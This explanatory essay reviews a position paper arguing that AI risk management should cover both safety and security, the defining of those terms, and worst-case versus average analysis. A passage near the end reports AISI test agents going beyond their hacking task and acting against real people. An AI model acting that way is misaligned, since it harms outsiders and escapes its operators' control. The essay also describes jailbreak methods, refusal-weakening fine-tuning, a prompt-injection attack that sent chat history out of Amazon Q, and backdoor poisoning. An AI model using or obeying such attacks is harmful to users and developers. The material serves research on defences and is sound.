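# The argument that AI risk management must cover both safety and security

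## What does the paper argue, and what prompted it?

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* is a position paper that 25 researchers posted as a preprint in May 2024. They argue that people who manage the risks of AI systems should state explicitly that their work covers two objectives: safety, which means preventing a system from harming people and the world around it, and security, which means protecting the system from harm and exploitation by malicious actors. Risk management is the continuing process of finding, assessing, reducing and monitoring a system's risks. Companies, regulators and academics all take part in it, but they often use "safety" and "security" differently or use one word for both objectives.

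The paper defines its terms, but its thesis does not depend on everyone adopting those definitions. Someone who calls the whole field "AI safety", or all of it "AI security", can still accept the recommendation, which concerns what a plan covers and whether its writers have spelled that out. The danger is that nobody takes responsibility for a class of risks, which can happen if a developer promises "safety" and a regulator takes the word to include defence against attackers when the developer did not mean that.

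Xiangyu Qi, Yangsibo Huang, Peter Henderson and Prateek Mittal led the work from Princeton University. Qi was then a doctoral candidate studying safety and security vulnerabilities in AI, with support from an OpenAI grant for alignment research among other sources, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Qi and colleagues define terms, sort existing research and policy documents by them, and work through two cases. They mainly compare the two fields by what they protect, which threats they assume, how they frame their problems, and how governance and liability treat them. Because the paper contains no new experiments, its argument depends on whether these distinctions hold up and whether the cited examples support them.

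### Attacks on aligned models

The immediate reason for the paper was a discovery about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a request for bomb-making instructions about as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers therefore add alignment training, which makes the model follow human intentions, including by refusing harmful requests. The main technique in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from causing harm, such as trained refusals and filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

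Refusals of this kind work reasonably well on people who ask plainly, but much less well on an adversary, someone who deliberately tries to make a system fail and adapts to its defences. The model has learned to refuse from examples, and an adversary can look for requests that resemble none of them. By early 2024, researchers had published many jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The methods that Qi and colleagues cite include translating the request into a language with little training text, writing it in cipher, applying persuasion techniques that people use on one another, and subtly altering an image that accompanies the text.

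Security researchers start on such a problem by writing down a threat model, which states who or what could cause a failure, and with what access, knowledge and aims. One threat model is a bored teenager typing into a chat window. Another is a criminal group that has downloaded the model and can retrain it. A safeguard that is adequate against the teenager may be worthless against the group. Alignment researchers had mostly assumed a threat closer to the teenager, often without saying so. In their 2023 essay *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Arvind Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar complained that people had come to see human-feedback training as a catch-all for the very varied harms that language models can do. Narayanan later co-wrote the paper discussed here, which has 25 authors.

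Seven months before the position paper, Qi, Henderson, Mittal and others had found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, whether or not the customer intends it. In fine-tuning, a customer trains a finished model a little further on the customer's own data. Their study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), noted that existing safeguards restrict what a model does when people query it, but do not cover what happens once customers can retrain it. An attacker can use that access to weaken the refusals deliberately. Customers with no bad intent also weakened them, to a lesser extent, by fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets.

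Results like these led two research communities that had grown up separately to work on the same systems. Refusal training came out of safety research, while systematically trying to break defences is a habit of security research. Once outsiders could switch a refusal off, its value in preventing harm depended on how well it was protected from tampering, which is a security task. Security also depends on safety, because a jailbroken chatbot may hurt people who have nothing to do with the company whose system the attacker compromised.

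### Four ways to draw the line

The AI safety and security communities had no shared vocabulary for AI risk. Qi and colleagues list several conflicting usages that were current when they wrote.

The narrowest definition treats safety as the study of accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described an accident as a case where a designer wants one thing and the finished system does something else that causes harm. Their example was a fictional cleaning robot. It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route, disables its own vision because it is rewarded for an office free of visible mess, and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting with mopping strategies. They described five such research problems, none of which involves anyone attacking the robot. The paper gives one line each to security, meaning what a malicious adversary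 can do to a machine-learning system, and abuse, meaning how to prevent people from using such systems to harm others. Both appear near the end, in a list of related topics that also includes privacy and fairness. Raji and Dobbe, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), later matched three of the five problems with real cases and broadened the definition to include the social setting in which people deploy a system.

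*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) puts most of security inside machine learning (ML) safety. It divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", and nearly all of it involves adversaries. Robustness includes withstanding attacks as well as freak events. Monitoring includes spotting malicious users and finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and triggers later. Systemic safety includes cybersecurity, because an intruder who exploits the surrounding software may gain control of the AI system. There is also a technical reason for defining safety this broadly. A system trained to maximise a learned measure of success will tend to find the errors in that measure, much as an attacker would, so methods for resisting attack are useful for alignment even when there is no attacker.

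John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both the paper that set adversaries aside and the one that considered them, so the difference between the papers is not a quarrel between camps.

Thacker (2023), in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, treated safety as part of security. The post used "AI security" as the overarching term for alignment (preventing AI from killing people), safety (preventing it from producing bomb instructions, racism or incitement to violence) and red teaming, which Thacker limited to testing models for safety. Thacker then proposed three new categories for what most security engineers would recognise as their own work: protecting applications built on models, protecting the models themselves from theft and poisoned data, and protecting the open-source software around them. This short blog post carries less weight than the research papers, but Thacker's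 complaints were practical. Job advertisements and online communities used the terms so loosely that people could not tell which field they were looking at.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) distinguished alignment, safety and security. Alignment concerns whether a system does what people intended. Safety concerns whether the system harms its surroundings, which it may do even while working as intended. Security concerns whether hostile surroundings can harm the system. Khlaaf took the definitions of safety and security from established engineering practice, and Qi and colleagues distinguish the two by the same directions of harm.

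If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, Amodei and colleagues would class this as abuse or a security problem, outside the accidents they set out to study. Hendrycks and colleagues would call it a safety failure. Thacker also puts bomb instructions under safety, but treats safety as a branch of security. Khlaaf would call the trick a security threat and the resulting danger to the public a safety matter, but would assign the refusal training that failed to alignment, which Khlaaf does not count as part of safety. Managers given a budget for "AI safety" could therefore reasonably disagree about whether it should pay for defences against that user.

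Researchers still have not agreed on how to define safety and security. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) begins by noting that there is no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes another pair of definitions, based on intent.

### Two funding programmes

In the United States, a research funder had already separated safety from security in deciding what to support. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, invited proposals for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, as partners. The call, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years, in about nine grants a year of up to $1.5 million each. The announcement to the AI safety community, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety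 research*, followed a year of negotiation. NSF counted robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare extreme events and reliability under human error as aspects of safety, and asked applicants to test their systems against "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" conditions. But it excluded research on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme.

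In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, set up a programme on defending AI against adversaries, called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The announcement, DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), used the example of a stop sign with altered markings. A human driver still sees a stop sign, but a self-driving car's software mistakes it for a 45 mph speed limit sign and the car accelerates through the junction. Existing defences tended to stop only the particular attack they were designed for, and DARPA wanted defences that would work against broad categories of attack. Researchers in the programme later produced a shared testbed, a software toolbox and a dataset of physical "patches" that fool object detectors, all listed on the programme page, DARPA's *GARD*. Bo Li, one of the position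 paper's 25 authors, had GARD funding.

Qi and colleagues cite the two programmes as evidence that funders treat safety and security as different goals, and the documents clearly support this. They are weaker evidence of neglect, since both goals had a sponsor and two agencies may divide a subject for good administrative reasons. But the NSF rule did make joint work difficult. A team that wanted to study how one safeguard fails both by accident and under attack could not have included the work on attacks in its NSF proposal.

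The terms "safety" and "security" did not follow this division. When DARPA announced its programme on adversaries, it called the problem an "acute safety challenge". That description is reasonable, since a car that runs a stop sign can injure people whatever the cause.

### The new institutes and the argument over their scope

By the time the paper appeared, governments were setting up permanent institutes for AI safety, a term whose meaning was disputed. The United Kingdom turned its existing task force on advanced AI into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States created an institute of the same name under its National Institute of Standards and Technology. Qi and colleagues mention both and call a clear understanding of safety and security "particularly urgent" for them, because the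 institutes' staff would soon have to turn a mandate for "safety" into tests and standards.

The British and US governments did not mean the same thing by "safety". On the eve of the British launch, Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to the "full spectrum" of AI risk, which covered threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) discusses the speech. In March 2024, a panel of the committee that advises the White House on AI considered what counted as AI safety. *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024) reported the dispute over that question and noted that the US institute's mandate included nuclear weapons, privacy and workforce skills.

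Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making sure that banks' software grants loans fairly, because the risks are different. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also works on extinction risks, advised people to just name the problem they meant. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on an AI bill of rights, replied that safety work had always had a broad scope and that Britain's narrow focus on technical problems in future systems was new.

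Qi and colleagues cite this episode, which shows that in early 2024 even people advising the US government did not agree on the scope of "AI safety". But the two sides were arguing about extinction and bias, and Albergotti's account does not mention whether a safety institute should defend models against attackers. That omission fits Qi and colleagues' concern better than the dispute does, because people can argue at length about how broad a term should be without noticing that they disagree about adversaries. The UK has since renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute, as Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee.

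The paper is most concerned with a misunderstanding that can arise even when nobody disagrees. Academics who work on AI often use "AI safety" to include security, much as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Policymakers may know the words from other regulated industries, where safety and security are separate subjects with separate experts, and so understand only the narrower sense. The academics then believe they have asked for protection against attackers, while the officials write rules about accidents. Both groups use the term correctly by the standards of their own field, so the misunderstanding is hard for either to notice. NSF, by contrast, put its exclusion of adversaries in writing, so applicants who read the whole call would know about it.

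## How do safety and security differ in aims, threats and methods?

To prevent such misunderstandings, Qi and colleagues compare the two fields in a framework. Its first three parts, on aims, threats and the framing of problems, concern how researchers and engineers work. The fourth, on governance and liability, covers the separate rules, agencies and legal duties that have developed around safety and security, mostly in older industries. Qi and colleagues present the differences as historical tendencies and accept that the two fields overlap on many problems.

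### Aims

Safety work addresses harms ranging from a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, or a chatbot giving misleading information, to a future system escaping human control. Security work protects particular parts or properties of a system, such as the training data, the reliability of the model's answers, or the privacy of the records it learned from.

The distinction between safety and security, and the confusion about it, predate the current debate about AI. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared how the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications define the two terms, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Bloomfield and Rushby, like Khlaaf, distinguished them by the direction of harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for separate Chinese terms, adopts their summary but warns that it is not a complete definition,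 since a security event can become a safety accident.

Qi and colleagues describe how a security failure can lead to a safety failure. An attacker compromises one of the system's security properties, the system then behaves abnormally, and that behaviour hurts people or damages property. This is why they regard security as often a precondition for safety. But a security failure need not lead to a safety failure. If someone copies the secret instructions that a company gives its chatbot, confidentiality has failed even if nobody outside the company suffers.

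Because safety and security have different aims, their assessments require different information. Security researchers can study whether an attacker can break a safeguard without first determining how much damage would follow. Qi and colleagues apply this abstraction to the dispute over whether jailbreaks matter. Safety assessors must consider the damage, which depends on where people use the system. Khlaaf therefore wants every assessment tied to an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Nobody has defined these conditions for general-purpose chatbots, and Khlaaf argues that this makes their overall safety nearly impossible to evaluate.

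Khlaaf also disagrees with treating the two aims as equals in every assessment. In safety engineering, a hazard is any condition that can lead to harm, and a threat from an attacker is one kind of hazard. Khlaaf argues that if harm to people is the main concern, a safety assessment can often include the security analysis. The reverse works less well, because threat modelling starts from what an outsider could do to the system and was not designed to find harm the system causes without an attack. Qi and colleagues could accept this with little change to their position, since their recommendation requires only that someone explicitly cover both aims.

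### Accidents and adversaries

Safety work has mostly studied unintended failures, which arise when developers specify a goal carelessly or when the world no longer resembles the training data. Security work assumes an adversary who may plant false examples in the training data or alter an image.

*Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022) explains that engineers expect ordinary hazards, such as weather and human error, to stay within certain parameters, whereas an intelligent adversary looks for actions outside the limits the designers considered. An attacker who meets a new defence will also try to go round it, while wind does not change direction because an engineer has reinforced one side of a bridge.

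*AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates the point with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can append a checksum, a number calculated from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if noise has corrupted the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. A checksum is adequate for detecting noise but not forgery, because a forger can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. Detecting forgery requires a message authentication code, which nobody can calculate without a secret key.

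Qi and colleagues argue that refusal training and content filters reduce accidental harm even though jailbreaks can defeat them. They point to a 2019 finding by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich that a defence against deliberately altered images made an image classifier noticeably better at handling ordinary image corruption, although attackers had already learned to bypass the defence. A developer who discarded it for failing against attackers would have made the classifier worse for ordinary users.

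Qi and colleagues admit that the division between accident and adversary is a simplification. Some attacks are clearly deliberate, such as those that researchers compute from the model's internal gradients. But casual users also send hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. Qi and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users goaded into posting offensive messages in 2016. A prankster who means no harm may type exactly what an attacker would type. The developer can only guess at the motive from the input, so a defence that depends on knowing the motive will not work. Pranksters are also numerous enough for a developer to estimate how often they succeed, as with accidents, but that estimate no longer holds once one of them posts a working trick online and thousands of people copy it.

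### Average loss and worst-case loss

Accident rates stay fairly stable while people keep using a system in the same way, so a safety team with enough data can estimate how often each kind of failure occurs, although rare events may still surprise it. Past data are a poor guide to attacks because attackers change their methods. Qi and colleagues conclude that probabilistic analysis suits safety and worst-case analysis suits security, a difference that appears in the mathematics of training a model.

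The usual objective in machine learning, which much safety work also uses, is to minimise expected loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is the correct answer, such as "stop sign". The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss, $L(\theta,x,y)$, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The distribution $D$ describes how often each pair of input and correct answer occurs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The developer's goal is to choose the parameters that give the lowest average loss. Refusal training fits this pattern. Testers write examples of prohibited requests, which stand in for $D$, so the training helps to the extent that later requests resemble those examples.

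For security, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change the adversary makes to the input, and $S$ is the set of changes the adversary may choose from. Mathematicians call the form minimax because it minimises a maximum. For each photograph, the adversary finds the permitted change that does the most damage, and the developer looks for parameters that keep that damage small. Adversarial training does this in practice by attacking the training images and training the model on the attacked versions.

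The set $S$ defines the threat model mathematically. Mądry and colleagues allowed the adversary to change every pixel of an image, but each by no more than a small fixed amount. A model that resists every change in $S$ cannot be fooled by such small alterations. This guarantee does not cover a sticker on a stop sign, because the sticker changes a few pixels by much more than the limit.

The formula still averages over inputs because this adversary can alter a photograph but cannot choose which photograph the model receives. Someone attacking a chatbot writes the entire prompt, so the average is removed and the developer has to minimise $\max_{x\in S} L$, the loss on the most damaging prompt anyone could write.

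The experiments also show how much a security score depends on the assumed attacker. Mądry and colleagues trained one model to recognise handwritten digits and another to classify small colour photographs. Against the strongest attacks they tried, the digit model was right more than 89% of the time and the photograph model 46%. Against weaker attackers who could not see inside the models, the figures rose to more than 95% and 64%.

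Nobody can compute the maximum loss exactly for a large neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by changing an image in small steps within the permitted set, each in the direction that raised the loss. They ran this search from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from each dataset and kept reaching similar losses. They took this as strong evidence that they had found roughly the worst case, but acknowledged that isolated, much worse points might exist. An average is easier to trust because a random sample gives an estimate with a known margin of error, whereas the worst attack found shows only that the true worst case is at least that bad.

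### Two worked examples

Suppose a safeguard fails only when a request contains one odd combination of words, and ordinary users enter it by accident once in a million uses. In 10 million uses, the developer should expect about 10 failures, give or take about three. Whether 10 is acceptable depends on what each failure does. An attacker who knows the combination can type it in and succeed every time, so the one-in-a-million rate applies only to accidental failures.

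Ordinary testing would probably miss this flaw, because a test of 10,000 typical requests has only about a 1% chance of including the fatal combination. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers usually test on hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in public use handle billions a day. At a billion uses a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about a thousand times.

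Now take a safeguard with a different weakness. It fails at random in 0.1% of attempts, whatever the request, and each attempt is independent of the others. If $p$ is the chance of failure on one attempt, the safeguard survives $n$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. With 5,000 attempts it is about 99.3%. An attacker with a simple script can easily make that many attempts unless the provider notices and closes the account.

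Over 10 million ordinary uses, the safeguard with the odd combination fails about 10 times and the randomly failing one about 10,000 times, so the first is a thousand times better by average loss. Against an attacker who knows the combination, the second is better. The first fails immediately, while the attacker needs nearly 700 attempts to have an even chance of breaking the second.

The 63% figure depends on the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success. Jones and colleagues use a more general formula:

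$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that query number $i$ produces the harmful behaviour, and $\prod$ means that the terms are multiplied together. When they measured these chances, many queries had small but non-zero values, and much of the risk often came from the few queries with the highest values. A single average hides this. An average failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every query fails 0.1% of the time, or that one query in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do. The attacker's chance of success can be very different in the two cases:

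| What the attacker does | Every query fails 0.1% of the time | One query in 1,000 always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Draws 1,000 queries at random | 63% | 63% |
| Repeats one random query 1,000 times | 63% | 0.1% |
| Tries the weakest query once | 0.1% | 100% |

Assuming that failures are independent can therefore lead a developer to overestimate the danger from someone who repeats one request and badly underestimate the danger from someone who knows where to look for weaknesses. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their attempts improve. The assumption is also misleading when a developer combines safeguards. Two filters that each miss 0.1% of harmful requests would together miss one in a million if their failures were unrelated. But if the same cipher defeats both, the second filter adds almost no protection against anyone who uses that cipher.

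Some recent safety research tries to estimate the risk from rare worst cases directly. Jones and colleagues measured the riskiest queries in a small test and extrapolated to a much larger number of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise models the chance that the worst of $n$ future queries will exceed a chosen level of risk. These methods weaken the contrast between safety as concerned with averages and security as concerned with worst cases. But they still draw their queries from a fixed distribution, and the simulated attackers in Jones and colleagues' misuse tests did not adapt to the model's defences.

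### When one failure is enough

Qi and colleagues call the evaluation of security "more binary" than that of safety, because a single successful attack can largely discredit a defence. If a defence is claimed to stop every permitted attack, one counterexample refutes the claim. The claim that a safety measure halves the number of collisions is about a rate, so it would take a run of collisions, not just one, to count against it. An attack can also be repeated, unlike most accidents, because the person who finds it can use it again or publish it.

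Security researchers test defences with adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who exploits knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. Defences that have survived older attacks often fail this test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) circumvented twelve defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

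The rule has two limits. An attack outside the stated threat model does not refute the defence, although it may show that the threat model was too narrow. One successful attack also does not refute a claim to resist most attacks. For example, the photograph classifier failed more than half the time under attack, yet Mądry and colleagues could still reasonably present it as progress.

In safety, one accident can sometimes be decisive. Khlaaf objects to treating software failures as random, like those of worn-out hardware parts. A software failure usually has a definite cause in the design and will recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design. A single crash may therefore reveal a fault in every copy of the system. A failure rate still has some meaning, because the conditions that trigger the fault may arise at a steady rate, but it holds only while people use the system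 as they did when the rate was measured. This makes the probabilistic view of safety less well founded than Qi and colleagues suggest, though they do allow for rare surprises.

Recent tests of commercial models also show that security varies by degree. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference between two models, released six months apart, in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a similar improvement at the institute, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. A pass-or-fail test would not show this improvement, which matters to defenders because many people will spend 10 minutes on an attack, but far fewer have the skill and patience for 7 hours.

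*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures an attacker's effort in money. It ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than 300 dollars, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. Knowing that a model can be broken is enough to reject a claim that nobody can jailbreak it, but most decisions about releasing a model also depend on how much the jailbreak costs.

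### Two lists of problems

Qi and colleagues also sort research problems into a safety list and a security list, which they keep from overlapping to highlight the contrast. They divide the safety list into safe usability and safe operation.

Safe usability covers the qualities a system needs for people to use it safely under intended conditions. These include coping with situations unlike the training data, giving truthful answers, being aligned with human values, and allowing people to inspect why it gave an answer. They also include calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about 90 of them are right. Users of an overconfident model cannot tell which answers need checking.

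Safe operation requires people to use an AI system only for tasks it suits, keep control of it if it acts on its own, and avoid relying on it too much. For example, some lawyers relied too much on ChatGPT when they cited court cases it had made up.

The security list follows the three properties that information security traditionally protects. One of these, confidentiality, means keeping restricted information from people who have no right to it. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how to attack Amazon's business assistant, Q, through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The instructions made Q produce a link that sent the user's chat history to the attacker's server if the user clicked it.

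Integrity means that a system does its job without unauthorised interference and that nobody has tampered with its data. An attacker can violate it by adding a few manipulated examples to the training data, which can plant a backdoor in the model. Availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it. Attackers can threaten it with "sponge examples", which are inputs designed to consume as much energy and time as possible and can slow the service for everyone else.

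Separate lists hide some shared problems. Refusing harmful requests is on the safety list, under alignment, while jailbreaks are on the security list, under integrity, so two teams with one list each could both be working on the same problem. The security list also has no counterpart to safe operation. Qi and colleagues explain that AI security researchers had paid little attention to everyday practice, although in conventional computing a weak password or a missed update can undo good encryption.

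### When the aim and the cause come apart

The lists combine two distinctions. One concerns the aim, which is to prevent harm either to the world or to the system. The other concerns the cause, which is either an accident or an adversary. Crossing them gives four kinds of failure:

| | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm to the world** | A self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual light | A fraudster uses a chatbot, working as built, to write letters to victims |
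| **Harm to the system** | A developer's mistake exposes users' stored chats | An intruder extracts private records from a model's training data |

The car is a safety problem and the intruder is a security problem under any of the definitions discussed here. The exposed chats and the fraudster are harder to classify.

Qi and colleagues define security as protection from malicious actors, which seems to exclude an accidental leak of users' chats. But they define confidentiality as keeping restricted information from unauthorised people, and the leak breaches that even though nobody intended it. Their list of security problems is therefore wider than their definition of security. The leak is also a safety problem because it harms the users whose chats it exposes. A safety team might leave it to the security team because it involves data, while a security team that looked only for attackers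 would miss it.

The fraudster is an adversary but leaves the system intact. A request for a polite letter about an overdue payment is harmless in itself, so the fraudster needs no jailbreak. A security review that checks only for leaks, tampering and loss of availability would find nothing wrong. Qi and colleagues treat malicious use as a joint problem, in which security protects the safeguards that safety researchers build. That works when the criminal has to defeat a safeguard. In this case the developer would have to look for other signs of fraud, such as patterns in the account's activity over time.

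Other definitions divide the table differently. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) counts unacceptable outcomes for people as safety matters "whether accidental or adversarial", which covers the whole top row. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* sorts by intent, and therefore by column, so the fraudster is a security problem. Qi and colleagues define the terms by row but describe the typical threats by column. Their approach works if readers remember that the columns describe what researchers usually study, and that a plan covering only the car and the intruder omits half the cases in the table.

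A single event can also move from one cell of the table to another. An altered stop sign first harms the system, by causing a car's software to misread it, and then harms the world if the car hits someone. It is easier to place each stage of such an event in the table than the event as a whole.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, make it harder to tell accidents from attacks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents being tested for hacking ability went beyond their task and used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. The operators caused this by accident, but it would have looked like an attack to the people affected. It was one of several cases in which agents acted in ways their operators had not intended during tests. AISI paused its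 riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming, it restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them.

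## Which confusions does the paper warn against?

Qi and colleagues warn several times against using test results for one of these four kinds of failure to draw conclusions about another. Some of these inferences apply a result about attackers to ordinary users, and some do the reverse. They can lead a developer to discard a useful safeguard or trust an inadequate one.

### Dismissing a safeguard because attackers can break it

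Qi and colleagues argue that a safeguard should be judged separately for each threat model. Some people doubted that refusal training was worth much after researchers showed that jailbreaks defeat it, but refusals that attackers can defeat still reduce accidental harm. By the same reasoning, a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies AI-generated text or images, may be worth having even if a forger can remove it.

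Their evidence comes from image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wanted to know how classifiers cope with damage that no attacker designed. They took test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, motion blur, random noise and JPEG compression. With five levels of severity for each kind, this produced 75 corruptions. A second test used sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture tilted, brightened or slid sideways by a small amount at each step. The label should stay the same throughout, so they measured how often it changed:

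$$FP=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big(f\big(x_j^{(i)}\big)\neq f\big(x_{j-1}^{(i)}\big)\Big)$$

This is the flip probability. There are $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, $x_j^{(i)}$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$, and $f$ gives the classifier's label for it. The term $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the label differs from the previous frame's label and 0 otherwise. For sequences of random noise, each frame was compared with the clean original instead. The results were poor even without an attacker. When only the scale of a picture changed, ResNet-18, a common network, switched its label at 15.6% of the steps.

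The defence was adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Logits are the raw scores a network gives to the possible labels, and the method trains the network to give similar scores to a clean image and an attacked copy of it. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye bypassed the defence the same year. Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless tested a publicly available network trained this way, on sequences made from a smaller dataset called Tiny ImageNet. Its average flip probability was 41% lower in relative terms, so a network that had switched labels at 10 steps in every 100 would switch at about six. Its five most likely labels also reshuffled 40% less.

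That finding comes from one network on one small dataset, and a classifier can score well on the measure by being consistently wrong. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) contradicts it, reporting that the usual form of adversarial training could strongly reduce a network's robustness to common corruptions, especially fog and changes in contrast. Ford and colleagues had found a gain on small colour photographs and a loss on handwritten digits. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) concludes that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

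These results undermine any general claim that defences against attackers also help ordinary users, but Qi and colleagues do not need that claim. If the two kinds of robustness are independent, knowing that a defence fails under attack does not tell us how well it works in fog, so someone has to measure that directly. The independence result arguably supports their point better than the experiment they cite.

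Noise in photographs is also some way from the harm a chatbot can do, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, gives a closer example. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model and what it found.) Without standing instructions, the model responded appropriately throughout in 60% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. With the written instructions Anthropic gives it on its consumer site, the figure was 94%. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 percentage points, but the ranges do not overlap. On their own, a few paragraphs of instructions would do little to stop a determined attacker, but they could make a very large difference for people in distress, most of whom are not attacking anything.

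A breakable safeguard can cause harm if its owner mistakes it for a strong one and so releases a more dangerous model. Qi and colleagues therefore want assessors to state what each assessment covers, so that nobody expects more from a safeguard than its tests support.

### Trusting good behaviour to prevent misuse

The paper's first case study, on malicious use, examines that mistake. Preventing crimes against people outside the system is a safety aim, and alignment training teaches the model to refuse to help with them. Qi and colleagues expect a determined criminal to keep looking for a way round the refusal, so the developer must also defend it. This is a security task with its own body of research on attacks and defences. Red teamers, who test a system by trying to make it fail, should therefore specify which kind of attacker they have in mind.

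Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 suggest that a model's good behaviour is not a reliable sign of how well it is protected against attack. The company tested the model with openly harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.94% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Yet it held up about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker seeking help with hacking, and the underlying model resisted prompt injection better than any earlier Claude model on an outside benchmark.

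The comparison is rough. Anthropic grades responses to the plain requests strictly, and most of the model's shortfall against Opus 5, another recent Claude model, came from questions about illegal drugs. The model often refused these requests but then added practical detail meant to reduce harm. The hacking test also included classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Still, anyone who judged the new model's resistance to attack from its ordinary refusals would have expected a decline.

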